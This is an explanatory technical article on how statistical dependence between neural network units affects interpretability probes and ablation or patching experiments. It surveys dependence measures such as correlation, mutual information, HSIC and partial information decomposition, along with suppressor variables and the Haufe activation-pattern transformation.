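# How reliable are probes and cuts on internal neurons that depend on one another

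## What probes and cuts are, and why independence might matter

An artificial neural network is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers that a training procedure has adjusted, often billions of them, rather than from rules a person wrote. Someone can read every one of those numbers and still not know why the network labelled a certain photograph "sports car". Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to find out. Two of its standard tools are probing, in which researchers train a small model to read some property of the input from the network's internal values, and cutting, in which they change some of those values and observe the output. Both give clearer results when the internal values vary and act independently of one another. In trained networks they mostly don't, so it is unclear how far to trust an explanation based on a probe or a cut.

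### Neurons, activations and directions

A network computes in stages called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, forms many weighted sums of them and usually puts each sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A neuron is one of these sums together with its function, and its output is the neuron's value. A layer's activation is the full list of values it produces for one input. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and their layers produce one activation per token.

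An activation can be treated as a point in a space with one axis per neuron. A direction in this space is a weighted combination of neurons. For example, if two neurons have values 3 and 1, the reading along the direction (0.6, 0.8) is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6. A single neuron is a direction with a weight of 1 on that neuron and 0 on the rest. Several directions together span a subspace. Neurons, directions and subspaces are all called "units", a term for anything inside the network whose value a researcher can read or change.

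Whether single neurons are worth studying depends on the layer. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) tests this by transforming a layer's coordinates with an invertible matrix M and building M⁻¹ into the weights that follow. If the model computes exactly what it did before, the choice of axes was arbitrary, and an explanation of coordinate 17 reflects only that choice. This is the case in the residual stream of a transformer (the architecture behind current language models), the running total to which every layer adds its output. Where a function such as the ReLU acts on each coordinate separately, M⁻¹ no longer undoes the transformation, and the axes may be meaningful. Elhage and colleagues typically reserve the word "neuron" for coordinates of that kind.

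### Three features in a plane

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, often as a direction in activation space. A network may have use for more features than it has neurons. Some features then have to share neurons, so the simplest arrangement, one neuron per feature, isn't possible.

A layer with only two neurons can represent three features. Each activation is a point on a plane, and the features "fur", "wheels" and "text" can be arrows of length 1 from the origin, spaced 120° apart. An input containing fur at strength 1 puts the activation at the tip of the fur arrow. Projecting that activation onto each arrow gives 1 for fur and −½ for both wheels and text, because those two arrows point partly the other way. A ReLU sets the negative values to 0, which leaves the correct strength for all three features.

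This works only when one feature is present at a time. If fur and wheels are both present at strength 1, their arrows add up to a point opposite the text arrow, and the readings are ½ for fur, ½ for wheels and −1 for text. If all three features are present, the arrows cancel and the activation sits at the centre, just as it does when none are present. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) use the same example in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* and point out that no decoder can distinguish those two inputs. Representing more features than a layer has dimensions is called superposition. It is useful when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because features then rarely occur together.

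"Polysemantic" neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, can occur without superposition, though people often take them as a sign of it. Shi and colleagues start with two features, each aligned with its own neuron, and rotate both feature directions by 45°. Both neurons then respond to both features, but the directions are still at right angles, and rotating them back recovers the features completely.

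### Reading at a slice, and cutting at it

Call the whole network f and its input x. Choose a layer, let h be everything the network does up to and including that layer, and let g be everything it does afterwards. Then

f(x) = g(h(x)).

*Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks* (Leino, Sen and colleagues, 2018) calls the pair ⟨g, h⟩ a slice of the network f. The equation f = g ∘ h holds only if h outputs everything g uses. In a transformer, the residual stream carries information around any one set of neurons, so for a slice at those neurons, h must also output the information that bypasses them. The definition allows this, and one of the paper's proofs uses an h that outputs the entire input plus the value of a single neuron.

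A probe takes h(x) as input and never runs g. Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing Artificial Neural Networks*, define a probe as a supervised model that learns the best mapping between activations and a set of properties, within limits on the form of the mapping. The idea comes from neuroscience, where researchers had trained such models on recordings of brain activity. Probes are usually linear, predicting w·h(x) + b, with the weights w and the offset b learned from labelled examples. The limit on form matters because a flexible enough probe can compute the property itself. Neuroscientists use the example of "decoding from the retina", in which a powerful decoder could name the objects in a scene from the retina's signals, but nobody would conclude that the retina recognises objects.

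A cut changes the activation z = h(x) by setting unit j to another value c, then runs g on the changed activation z′. The effect of the cut is the difference between g(z) and g(z′), measured on the output number of interest, such as the score of the word the model chose. Cuts differ in where c comes from.

- In ablation, c is meant to be uninformative. It may be zero, or the unit's mean over some set of inputs. To ablate a direction w, one subtracts from z its component along w, which is (z·w)w/‖w‖².
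- In patching, c is the value that the unit takes on a different input. Run a language model on "The capital of France is", but give one unit the value it had on "The capital of Italy is". If the answer moves from Paris towards Rome, the unit carries something about the country, and g responds to it.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) puts both ablation and patching under the heading "activation patching", which is common usage. The distinction is worth keeping because ablation tests what happens without a unit's information, while patching tests what happens with other information in its place. Setting a unit to zero has a further problem, since the unit may never take that value on real inputs.

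Leino and colleagues use a method related to the cut but based on small changes to a unit. They take the derivative of g with respect to unit j, which measures how fast the output changes as the unit's value changes, and average it over a "distribution of interest", a weighted collection of inputs.

### Explaining one output

We can use that distribution to define a local explanation, which accounts for one particular output. If all the weight is on a single photograph, the result explains why the network labelled that photograph as it did. Spreading the weight over all photographs of cats gives a more general account of how the network treats cats. Barez and colleagues make the same distinction in research on language models, separating work that traces the computation behind one query, which is local, from work that seeks the mechanism behind a whole task.

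Statistical dependence is a property of a set of inputs. On one input, every neuron has a single value, so there is nothing to correlate. Dependence can still affect local explanations, because hardly any of them use only the input they explain. The probe learned its weights from thousands of other examples, the mean used in ablation comes from a dataset, and the value used in patching comes from an input that somebody chose.

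Suppose a researcher says that the network called a photograph "sports car" because a certain unit detected a hard roof. This explanation is trustworthy only if three things are true. First, the unit's value tracks hard roofs rather than red paint or a low camera angle. Second, the network uses the unit, so a different value would have produced a different score. Third, the researcher would still identify the same unit using a fresh sample of photographs, or when cutting units by setting them to their mean instead of zero.

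A probe can decode information that the network does not use, and most of the trouble with probes comes from this gap. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on six levels. At the lowest level, some decoder does better than a guess made without the activation. At a higher level, an intervention on the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway, and at the highest, the account predicts the results of interventions it was not fitted to. They warn that the levels do not always imply one another. Barez and colleagues also ask that an explanation be complete and that people can understand it. Both are desirable, but a partial explanation can still be true, and trustworthiness as defined above does not require completeness.

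### The case for independent units

In the worst case, two neurons have equal values on every input. A probe then makes the same predictions whether it puts all its weight on the left neuron, all on the right, or half on each, so its weights cannot show which neuron the predictions should be attributed to. If the neurons are independent, moving weight from one to the other changes the predictions.

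Dependence between neurons also causes problems for cuts. If a researcher sets the left neuron to zero while the right one stays at 1, g receives a combination that no input ever produced, and nothing in training required any particular output for it. Leino and colleagues consider a network's behaviour unpredictable away from the data, so they require a measure of influence to depend only on points the data can reach. If the two neurons varied independently, a low left value with a high right one would be ordinary, and a researcher could change one neuron alone without producing an unfamiliar combination, as long as the new value was itself ordinary for that neuron.

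Cuts can also mislead when one neuron can substitute for another. Suppose g outputs the larger of the two neurons' values, and both values are 1. Zeroing either neuron alone leaves the output at 1, but zeroing both lowers it to 0. Someone who cuts one neuron at a time will conclude that neither matters. If g instead adds up its inputs with weights a₁, a₂ and so on, setting unit j to c reduces the output by aⱼ(zⱼ − c), whatever the other units' values are. The effects of single cuts then add up to the effect of cutting all the units together, so each unit has its own share of the output.

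A version of the same problem arises in voting theory, where the question is how much of a committee's decision to attribute to each member. Leino and colleagues cite a result by Straffin on two such measures, only one of which satisfies an axiom that the shares add up to the whole. Which measure is appropriate depends on how statistically independent the inputs are, so dependence affects how a share should be defined as well as adding noise to the shares.

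### The case against

None of this shows that a trained network contains independent units. For example, a network might use two neurons to store a compass bearing as a point on a circle. If all bearings are equally common, the first coordinate fixes the second up to its sign however the axes are rotated, so no two perpendicular directions in that plane are independent. The natural unit is the whole plane, because one coordinate alone doesn't determine the bearing. Barez and colleagues allow for this by defining features to include curved surfaces as well as straight directions.

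Superposition causes a similar problem. When there are more features than dimensions, the feature directions cannot all be at right angles, so a reading along one picks up some of the others. If a researcher looks for only as many independent units as there are neurons, there will be fewer units than features. According to Barez and colleagues, many behaviours also depend on distributed representations and several redundant pathways. If so, a description that leaves out the redundancy would be wrong.

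Units can also look independent even though the network does not use them. Elhage and colleagues remark that "cat" and "car" seem to be features in a way that "cat plus car" and "cat minus car" are not. But if "cat" and "car" are uncorrelated and vary equally much, their sum and difference are uncorrelated too. A method that looks only for uncorrelated units could therefore return either pair, even if every later layer uses "cat" and "car".

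Decomposability, the property that Elhage and colleagues consider most important, means that a feature's meaning does not depend on the values of the other features. A fur feature, for example, represents fur whether or not there are ears in the picture. Decomposability does not require features to be statistically independent, so fur and ears can still appear together in nearly every picture.

### Three things called independence

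People disagree partly because they use "independence" for at least three relations, and a network can have any of them without the others.

| Kind | What it says | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Independence of values | Knowing one unit's value leaves the probabilities of another's unchanged, over a set of inputs | The data and h |
| Independence of concepts | Knowing that one property is present leaves the probability of another unchanged | The data alone |
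| Independence of effects | What happens to the output when one unit changes is the same whatever the other's value | g |

The propeller shows how concepts and values part ways. Let fur, wheels and text each be present or absent, independently of one another, and let the first neuron's axis lie along the fur arrow. A value of 1 on the first neuron then occurs only when fur is present alone, so the second neuron must be at 0. A value of −½ occurs only when wheels or text is present alone, so the second neuron cannot be at 0. The concepts are independent and the neurons are not. (If the three concepts are equally common, the correlation between the two neurons is nevertheless zero, a first warning about how one measures these things.)

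Whether two neurons' values are independent also doesn't determine whether their effects are. If g multiplies two neurons with independent values, the effect of zeroing one is the product of both, so the effects interact completely. If g adds two neurons that are always equal, their values are completely dependent, but zeroing one changes g by the same amount whether or not the other is zeroed.

Having perpendicular directions is a fourth property, and it guarantees none of the other three. If a model stores fur and ears along perpendicular directions, a reading along each direction gives that feature without interference from the other. But the readings will still be just as correlated as fur and ears are in the photographs.

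Different kinds of dependence affect probes and cuts. Dependence between neurons' values affects how a probe divides its weight among them. Dependence between concepts in the training data affects whether the probe has learned the concept it is labeled with or another that often occurs with it. Dependence between neurons' effects determines whether the effects of single cuts add up. A method that transforms a layer until its units have independent values therefore directly addresses the problem of the probe's weights, but it can't change which properties occur together in the data, and it doesn't guarantee anything about what g does with the new units.

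## How dependence between neurons is measured

A researcher can test whether two neurons' values depend on each other by running the network on many inputs and recording both values each time. Each pair of values can be plotted as a point in a plane. All measures of dependence between values use these points, but they differ in which shapes they can detect and how many points they need. The researcher can't determine from these points alone whether the neurons' effects on the output depend on each other.

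### Pearson correlation

The Pearson correlation r is the average product of two neurons' deviations from their means, divided by both standard deviations:

r = E[(X − μ_X)(Y − μ_Y)] / (σ_X σ_Y)

The Pearson correlation between two neurons' activations runs from −1 to 1, and at 0 no straight line predicts one neuron from the other better than a constant does. It takes very little compute, since one matrix multiplication covers all 499,500 pairs in a layer of 1,000 neurons. Correlation is enough to find neurons that nearly duplicate each other, and researchers have used it to sort the neurons of language models into groups and keep one from each.

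Correlation can miss curved relations completely. Suppose X is −1, 0 or 1, equally often, and Y = X². Then X determines Y, but the correlation r is zero, because X and the product XY (also −1, 0 or 1) both have a mean of zero. The same happens for any X that is symmetric about zero and has finite moments, because the falling half of the parabola cancels the rising half.

### Mutual information

Mutual information compares how often each pair of values occurs with how often it would occur if the neurons were independent:

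I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))]

For continuous values, an integral replaces the sum. Mutual information also equals H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y), where the entropy H is the average number of bits needed to specify a value. Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger (2004), in *Estimating Mutual Information*, stress that mutual information, unlike correlation, is zero if and only if the two variables are strictly independent.

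The two neurons that store fur, wheels and text are dependent but uncorrelated. If each feature is present half the time, the first neuron's value always determines whether the second is at zero, but gives no information about the second's sign when it is nonzero. The second neuron is at zero half the time, so the two neurons' mutual information is exactly 1 bit.

If X and Y are jointly Gaussian, meaning that their cloud is a bell-shaped hill with elliptical contours, mutual information depends only on r:

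I(X; Y) = −½ log₂(1 − r²)

The formula gives 0.74 bits at r = 0.8 and 0.07 bits at r = 0.3. For comparison, the answer to a yes-or-no question gives 1 bit when both answers are equally likely. The formula can be very inaccurate for data that aren't Gaussian. In *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025) cubed one of two sets of Gaussian variables. Cubing is reversible, so it doesn't change the mutual information, but the estimate based on correlations failed.

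### Estimating it from samples

Nobody knows the probabilities p(x, y) for a real network, so researchers must estimate mutual information from recorded values. The obvious way is to divide each neuron's range into bins and count how often each combination of bins occurs. The estimate then depends on the choice of bins, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of neurons. With ten bins per neuron, two neurons have 100 combinations and ten neurons have ten billion.

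Kraskov and colleagues avoid bins by using distances between neighbouring points. Their method, known as the KSG estimator after their initials, works as follows for N points:

1. For each point, find its k-th nearest neighbour in the plane, taking the distance between two points to be the larger of their gaps in X and in Y.
2. Count how many other points are closer than that distance in X alone, ignoring Y. Call this n_x, and count n_y in the same way.
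3. Average over all points to get I ≈ ψ(k) + ψ(N) − ⟨ψ(n_x + 1) + ψ(n_y + 1)⟩.

Here ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers. The result is in nats, and dividing by 0.693 converts it to bits.

For example, if 1,000 points are spread evenly over a square and k = 3, a small square that holds three neighbours spans about 5.5% of each axis. The counts n_x and n_y are then both about 55, and the estimate, ln(3 × 1000 / 55²), is about 0. If Y nearly equals X instead, the points lie along a diagonal, so points close in X are also close in Y. Both counts fall to about 3, and the estimate rises to roughly 8 bits.

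KSG is a good choice for two neurons. In *A robust estimator of mutual information for deep learning interpretability*, Piras, Peiris and colleagues (2023) tested it on pairs of variables whose mutual information they could calculate exactly. With only 200 samples, its estimates were close to the true values, apart from some bias at intermediate strengths of dependence, such as a correlation of 0.4. Kraskov and colleagues found that its systematic error vanished whenever the variables were independent. They conjectured that this is true in general but could not prove it.

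Strong dependence is harder to measure. Gao, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2014) prove in *Efficient Estimation of Mutual Information for Strongly Dependent Variables* that the number of samples the KSG estimator needs grows exponentially with the true mutual information. The estimator treats the points as evenly spread within each small neighbourhood, which is false when they lie close to a thin line. Gao and colleagues don't consider this limit particularly troubling for detecting whether two neurons are independent at all.

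The number of dimensions matters more, because X and Y may each be a whole group of neurons. In many dimensions, even the nearest neighbours are far away, so the neighbourhoods become too large for the assumption that data are spread evenly inside them to hold. *Using Monte Carlo Tree Search to Calculate Mutual Information in High Dimensions* (2023) cites a bias of the order of N^(−1/D), where N is the number of samples and D is the number of dimensions of X and Y together. At that rate, halving the bias takes 4 times as many samples for two single neurons, and about a million times as many for two groups of ten.

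Abdelaleem and colleagues tested the KSG estimator on two sets of 500 variables that shared 4 bits of information. Its estimates ranged from 1 to 2.8 bits, even with 16,384 samples, and extrapolating to unlimited data didn't correct them. *Generalizing Geometric Partition Entropy for the Estimation of Mutual Information* (2024) reports experiments in which the estimate fell as dimensions were added, though the true value rose. Underestimates are a problem for interpretability because they make groups of neurons look more independent than they are.

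Other estimators train a neural network to distinguish true pairs (x, y) from shuffled ones. On the same 4-bit problem, the method of Abdelaleem and colleagues gave 4.1 ± 0.2 bits from 256 samples and 3.7 ± 0.1 from 16,384. The method assumes that a few underlying variables, ten in this test, account for the dependence, which may not hold in a language model. Abdelaleem and colleagues therefore repeat the estimate on smaller and smaller portions of the data and reject it if the trend is too irregular to extrapolate. A check like this seems necessary, because two versions of another neural method returned 131 and 412 bits.

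### The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion

In the parabola example, the correlation between X² and Y is 1. Two variables are independent exactly when no reasonably well-behaved function of one correlates with any such function of the other. The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) uses this fact to test a very large family of functions at once, without listing them.

It needs a kernel, a function that gives the similarity of two values. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−(x − x′)²/s²), which is 1 for equal values and falls towards 0 as they move apart. With m inputs, one fills an m × m table K with the similarities between all the X values, and a table L with those between all the Y values. After shifting each table so that its rows and columns average zero, one multiplies matching entries, adds up the products and divides by (m − 1)². In matrix form,

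HSIC ≈ tr(K H L H) / (m − 1)²

where H is the matrix that does the shifting. The result is large when inputs with similar X values also tend to have similar Y values.

An HSIC of zero implies independence if both kernels are "characteristic". A kernel implicitly computes a list of features from each value, and *Kernel-based independence and mean independence tests for weakly dependent data* (2026) defines a kernel as characteristic if the average of those features differs for any two different distributions. The Gaussian kernel is characteristic, but the linear kernel, k(x, x′) = xx′, is not. *Nonparametric Independence Testing for Small Sample Sizes* (2014) notes that HSIC with the linear kernel tests only linear relationships. For two neurons, this linear-kernel HSIC is the squared covariance. In the parabola example, HSIC is 0 with the linear kernel and about 0.048 with a Gaussian kernel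 with s = 1.

The choice of kernel therefore matters when reading published results. *End-to-End Training Induces Information Bottleneck through Layer-Role Differentiation* (Sakamoto and Sato, 2024) uses Gaussian kernels to compare a network's inputs with its hidden layers. *An Information Theory-inspired Strategy for Automatic Network Pruning* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2021) uses linear kernels throughout to compare layers with one another. Both papers call their measure nHSIC, for "normalised", but they also normalise it differently. A zero in the pruning study would rule out correlation between two layers, but not other kinds of dependence.

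HSIC is easier to estimate than mutual information. For a fixed, bounded kernel, its typical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, as Xu, Liu and Sutherland (2024) explain in *Learning Representations for Independence Testing*. However, the time and memory needed grow with m², so Sakamoto and Sato use small batches when they compute it during training. HSIC also has no natural unit. A value of 0.048 isn't an amount of information, and it would change with a different s. To judge whether the value exceeds chance, a researcher can shuffle the Y values many times and recompute HSIC each time.

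This test also works less well in many dimensions. Xu and colleagues took two visibly dependent variables and added dimensions of pure noise. With the usual rule for choosing s and a reasonably large sample, the test reliably found the dependence at 4 dimensions but not at 10 or 15. Learning the kernel from part of the data let them find it with far fewer samples. If a test finds no dependence in a large layer, the reason may just be a poorly chosen kernel.

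### When every pair is independent

Three variables can depend on one another even when every pair of them is independent. For example, suppose A and B are independent fair coin tosses, coded as 0 or 1, and C is their exclusive-or, which is 1 if the tosses differ and 0 if they match. The triple (A, B, C) is equally likely to be 000, 011, 101 or 110, so any two of the variables determine the third. But any two also take each of their four combinations of values a quarter of the time, which makes every pair independent. A table of pairwise correlations, mutual informations or HSIC values would therefore have only zeros off its diagonal.

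Total correlation extends mutual information to such cases. It is the sum of the separate entropies minus the joint entropy:

TC = H(X₁) + … + H(Xₙ) − H(X₁, …, Xₙ)

Each of the three variables has 1 bit of entropy. Their joint entropy is 2 bits because there are four equally likely triples, so the total correlation (TC) is 1 + 1 + 1 − 2 = 1 bit. TC is zero only if all the variables are independent as a group, so it is a natural quantity to reduce during training. The KSG estimator extends to TC, but each additional neuron adds a dimension.

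The weakness of total correlation is that it adds different kinds of dependence into one number. If C is an exact copy of A instead of the exclusive-or of A and B, the separate entropies still sum to 3 bits and the joint entropy is still 2 bits, so the total correlation is again 1 bit. But the two cases differ greatly for probes and cuts. If one neuron copies another, a probe can read A from either, and cutting one leaves the information available in the other. To read the exclusive-or of A and B from those two neurons, a probe needs both, and a linear probe fails even then.

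### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

Partial information decomposition separates these cases with respect to a target T, such as the correct label. The information that two neurons S₁ and S₂ carry about T has four parts: what only S₁ provides, what only S₂ provides, what either provides (redundant) and what only the two together provide (synergistic). Ordinary mutual information isn't enough to calculate them, because

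I(T; S₁, S₂) − I(T; S₁) − I(T; S₂) = synergy − redundancy.

The information two neurons jointly carry about a variable T, minus the sum of what each carries alone, equals their synergy minus their redundancy. This difference is 1 bit if the neurons are independent fair coins and T is their exclusive-or, and −1 bit if T is a fair coin and both neurons copy it. A pair with 1 bit of synergy and 1 bit of redundancy gives 0, as does a pair with neither. Measuring synergy and redundancy separately requires a definition of redundancy, and researchers have proposed several that disagree.

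*A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations based on Partial Information Decomposition* (Ehrlich, Schneider et al., 2022) applies one of these definitions to hidden layers. Obtaining each piece of information about the label requires observing some minimum number of neurons together. The average of this minimum, weighted by the size of each piece, is the layer's "representational complexity". A value of 1 means that every piece can be obtained from a single neuron. When two eight-level neurons together encode a label as an exclusive-or, the value is 1.89 rather than the expected 2 because of how the paper defines redundancy.

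Researchers trained a small network on images of handwritten digits and restricted each neuron to eight possible values. The restriction matters because a layer with continuous values almost always keeps its inputs distinct, so its true mutual information with the label stays constant and can't be used to track training. Over 20 training runs, representational complexity fell during training and was lower in later layers. In a second network, trained on photographs, complexity ended close to 1 in the last small layers.

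Low complexity is encouraging for anyone who wants to explain a network by single neurons, but it doesn't mean the neurons are independent. Information that five neurons all duplicate has a complexity of 1, since any one of them is enough to provide it. The downward trend in complexity across layers also depends on the measure used. Ehrlich and colleagues computed an older measure on the same network and found no such trend.

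The calculation takes too much computation for layers of ordinary size. Five neurons require 7,579 terms and six require more than 7.8 million, so the digit network had layers of only five neurons. Sampling five neurons from a larger layer doesn't solve this, because information that seems to need two of the sampled neurons may be available from a single neuron outside the sample. Treating groups of d neurons as single units is safer, because Ehrlich and colleagues prove that the layer's complexity lies between the value for the groups and d times that value.

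### Orthogonal and uncorrelated directions

Units can also be directions in activation space, and people often check the angle between two directions instead of the correlation between their readings. Two directions u and v are orthogonal if uᵀv = 0. Their readings for an activation z, uᵀz and vᵀz, are uncorrelated if uᵀCv = 0, where C is the covariance matrix of the activations. Only the second condition depends on the dataset.

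Suppose two neurons have variance 1 and correlation 0.8. Their own axes, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are orthogonal, but their readings are correlated, since uᵀCv = 0.8. The directions (1, 0) and (−0.8, 1) are not orthogonal, since uᵀv = −0.8, but their readings are uncorrelated because the second direction subtracts the part of neuron 2 that is linearly predictable from neuron 1. The sum and difference, (1, 1) and (1, −1), are orthogonal and have uncorrelated readings. Orthogonality and zero correlation coincide for every pair of directions only if C is a multiple of the identity matrix, as it is after whitening. Even then, uncorrelated readings may be dependent, as the parabola showed.

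*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) argues that ordinary angles are the wrong thing to check. A language model scores each possible next token by taking the inner product of its final activation with that token's output vector. Stretching the activations along one direction and compensating in the output vectors can change the angles without changing any score, so the angles are partly arbitrary, like the axes of the residual stream.

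They propose an inner product under which concepts that can vary separately are orthogonal. Gender and language are such concepts, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. A change from English to French and a change from English to Russian are not, since a word can't make both. For directions u and v that represent concepts among the output vectors, they estimate this "causal inner product" as

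⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ G⁻¹ v

where G is the covariance matrix of the output vectors over the whole vocabulary. This is the ordinary inner product after whitening the output vectors.

The formula for the causal inner product rests on the assumption that separable concepts are statistically independent when a word is drawn at random from the vocabulary, with every word equally likely. Words in real text are not equally likely, so two directions may be orthogonal under this inner product while activations along them are still correlated on real inputs. "Causal" here refers to which concepts can vary separately, and cutting one unit may still change the effect of another.

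### Functional interaction

Whether one unit's effect depends on another can only come from running the later layers. Let f(a, b) be the output when two units have the values a and b, with everything else held as it was on the input in question. The functional interaction is

Δ = f(a, b) − f(a, 0) − f(0, b) + f(0, 0).

The zeros stand for ablation, and a researcher could use the units' mean activations instead. Δ equals the sum of the effects of the two single cuts, minus the effect of cutting both units. If Δ is zero, the single effects add up to the effect of cutting both.

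Suppose two units, a and b, have a correlation of 0.8 and f = 2a + 3b. Then Δ = (2a + 3b) − 2a − 3b + 0 = 0 on every input, despite the correlation. Now suppose the units are independent coin flips, each 0 or 1, and f = ab. When both are 1, Δ = 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, because cutting either unit alone removes the whole output, so adding the two effects counts it twice. If f is instead the larger of the two values, either unit can substitute for the other, and Δ = 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 when both are 1.

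Δ applies only to one input and one replacement value. It can also miss interactions that involve a third unit. For example, if f = abc and c is 0, then Δ for a and b is 0, though it would be ab if c were 1. Testing every pair among 1,000 neurons takes about half a million runs of the later layers for a single input. Finally, f(a, 0) may use a combination of values that never occurs on real data, which is a serious problem in real interventions when units are strongly dependent.

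### Choosing a measure

Covariance is usually the right measure for the weights of a linear probe. A probe fitted by least squares depends on the neurons only through their means, their covariances with one another and their covariances with the label, so nonlinear dependence between neurons doesn't affect its weights. Covariance isn't enough to establish that two neurons are independent. HSIC with characteristic kernels can test for any kind of dependence, and mutual information measures its size in bits. Total correlation extends mutual information to a group of neurons. If the group is small enough, partial information decomposition shows whether the neurons' information about a label is duplicated or spread across them.

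The angle between two directions shows only whether adding something along one changes the reading along the other. To find out whether the effects of separate cuts add up, a researcher has to measure Δ, even if the units pass every test of statistical independence.

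## Probe weights on correlated neurons, and what whitening changes

A linear probe's weights depend on the covariances between neurons, so a neuron that carries no information about the label can receive a large weight if it helps cancel noise in a neuron that does. Statisticians call such a variable a suppressor.

*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) describes the problem for brain recordings, where researchers often treat a classifier's weights as a map of the brain. In its simplest example, one channel measures a signal of interest plus a disturbance such as the heartbeat, and another measures only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second channel from the first recovers the signal exactly, so the best weights are 1 and −1. Someone who ranks channels by the size of their weights would conclude that both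 contain the signal equally, and a surgeon who relied on that map might cut the wrong tissue.

### A noise unit with a large weight

Suppose unit 1 is the label y, which is +1 or −1 equally often, plus noise n₁. Unit 2 is only noise, n₂. Both noises are Gaussian with variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. If a probe subtracts k times unit 2 from unit 1, its output is

x₁ − k x₂ = y + (n₁ − k n₂).

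The label's part is the same for every k, but the variance of the remaining noise is 1 − 1.6k + k². It is smallest at k = 0.8, so the best weights are proportional to (1, −0.8).

At that setting the noise variance is 0.36, so its standard deviation is 0.6 instead of 1. The probe predicts the label from the sign of its output and is right about 95% of the time. Unit 1 alone gives 84% accuracy, and unit 2 alone gives 50%, which is no better than guessing. If a researcher drops unit 2 because it depends on unit 1, the remaining weight is easy to interpret, but the probe makes about three times as many errors.

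The weight on a suppressor can also be larger than the weight on the informative unit. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, show that the best weights for this kind of data are proportional to (1, −c s₁/s₂), where c is the correlation between the noises and s₁ and s₂ are their standard deviations. If the noise in unit 2 is much smaller than the noise in unit 1, the probe has to scale unit 2 up before subtracting it. Haufe and colleagues constructed a case with weights proportional to (1, 2), in which the label had a correlation of 0.83 with unit 1 and 0.04 with unit 2. The weight on unit 2 was positive because the noises were negatively correlated, so neither its size nor its sign showed how unit 2 was related to the label.

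### The same problem on a single input

Suppose that on one input, unit 1 is 0.4 and unit 2 is −1. The probe's output is 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, so it predicts +1. People often explain such predictions with attribution, which gives each unit an importance score. SHAP, a popular attribution method based on game theory, would in its usual form give unit 1 a score of 0.4 and unit 2 a score of 0.8.

These scores describe the probe's arithmetic correctly. If we set unit 2 to its mean of zero, the output falls to 0.4. Unit 2's low value only indicates that noise probably lowered unit 1 by about 0.8, and the probe corrects for that. It wasn't evidence for the label +1, although most people would take a score of 0.8 to mean that it was.

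Wilming and colleagues derived formulas for more than ten attribution methods on this kind of data. Most assign importance to the suppressor, including the gradient, SHAP and LIME, which fits a simple linear model around one input. The methods that assign it zero all use the correlations in the data, but a version of SHAP that accounts for dependence between inputs still gives the suppressor a nonzero score.

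Whether this is an error depends on what "important" means. Wilming and colleagues require an important unit to be statistically associated with the label. Someone who only wants to know what the probe computes could reply that −0.8 is the right answer. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) questions even the claim that a model "uses" a suppressor, because the model's output can be statistically independent of the suppressor's value. Here, the covariance between the output and unit 2 is 0.8 − 0.8 = 0, and since the noises are Gaussian, the two are independent.

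Both descriptions are accurate, but they support different explanations. The probe needs unit 2 to reach 95%, yet unit 2 doesn't detect the property the probe was trained to find. The weights alone don't show whether unit 2 carries the label. If the two noise terms were independent, a weight of −0.8 would mean that unit 2 tends to be lower when the label is +1.

### From weights to activation patterns

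The remedy from the 2013 paper is to ask how each unit varies with the probe's output, instead of how the probe combines the units. Subtract the means, write the output as ŝ = wᵀx, and describe the activation as

x = a ŝ + ε,

where ε is whatever part of the activation is uncorrelated with ŝ. The vector a is called the activation pattern. To find it, multiply both sides by ŝ and average over the data. The ε term disappears, which leaves E[xŝ] = a Var(ŝ). Since ŝ = xᵀw, the left side is E[xxᵀ]w, or the covariance matrix of the activations times the weights. Therefore

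a = Σₓ w / Var(ŝ).

Researchers often call this the Haufe transformation. In the example, unit 1 has a total variance of 2, because the label adds 1 to the noise variance. Multiplying the covariance matrix by the weights gives

- for unit 1, 2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−0.8) = 1.36
- for unit 2, 0.8 × 1 + 1 × (−0.8) = 0.

The output's variance is also 1.36, so the pattern is (1, 0). It correctly shows that only unit 1 reflects the label.

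For one common kind of probe, the pattern has a simpler form. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) finds the best boundary between two Gaussian classes that have the same covariance matrix Σ. Its weights are

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋),

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the mean activations of the two classes. Multiplying by Σ cancels Σ⁻¹ and leaves μ₊ − μ₋. Using the covariance of all the data, as above, gives the same direction, because mixing the classes adds variance only along the line between their means.

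The pattern of an LDA probe is just the difference between the class means, which a researcher could compute for each neuron separately without training a probe. Haufe and colleagues point out that this is also true of probes fitted by least squares. Training on all the neurons together improves the predictions but doesn't tell us more about where the label is represented. The equivalence isn't exact for logistic regression or for probes trained with a penalty on their weights.

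They also tested the transformation on 100 simulated datasets with 64 channels each. A distractor six times as strong as the signal overlapped with it in some channels. The weights of a logistic regression correlated at only 0.44 with the true map of the signal. Penalizing the weights raised this to 0.65 or 0.76, depending on the penalty, but large weights remained on channels with the distractor but no signal. These large weights were stable across repetitions, so a significance test wouldn't have exposed them. The patterns correlated at 0.96 to 0.99 with the true map, as did the plain covariance between each channel and the label.

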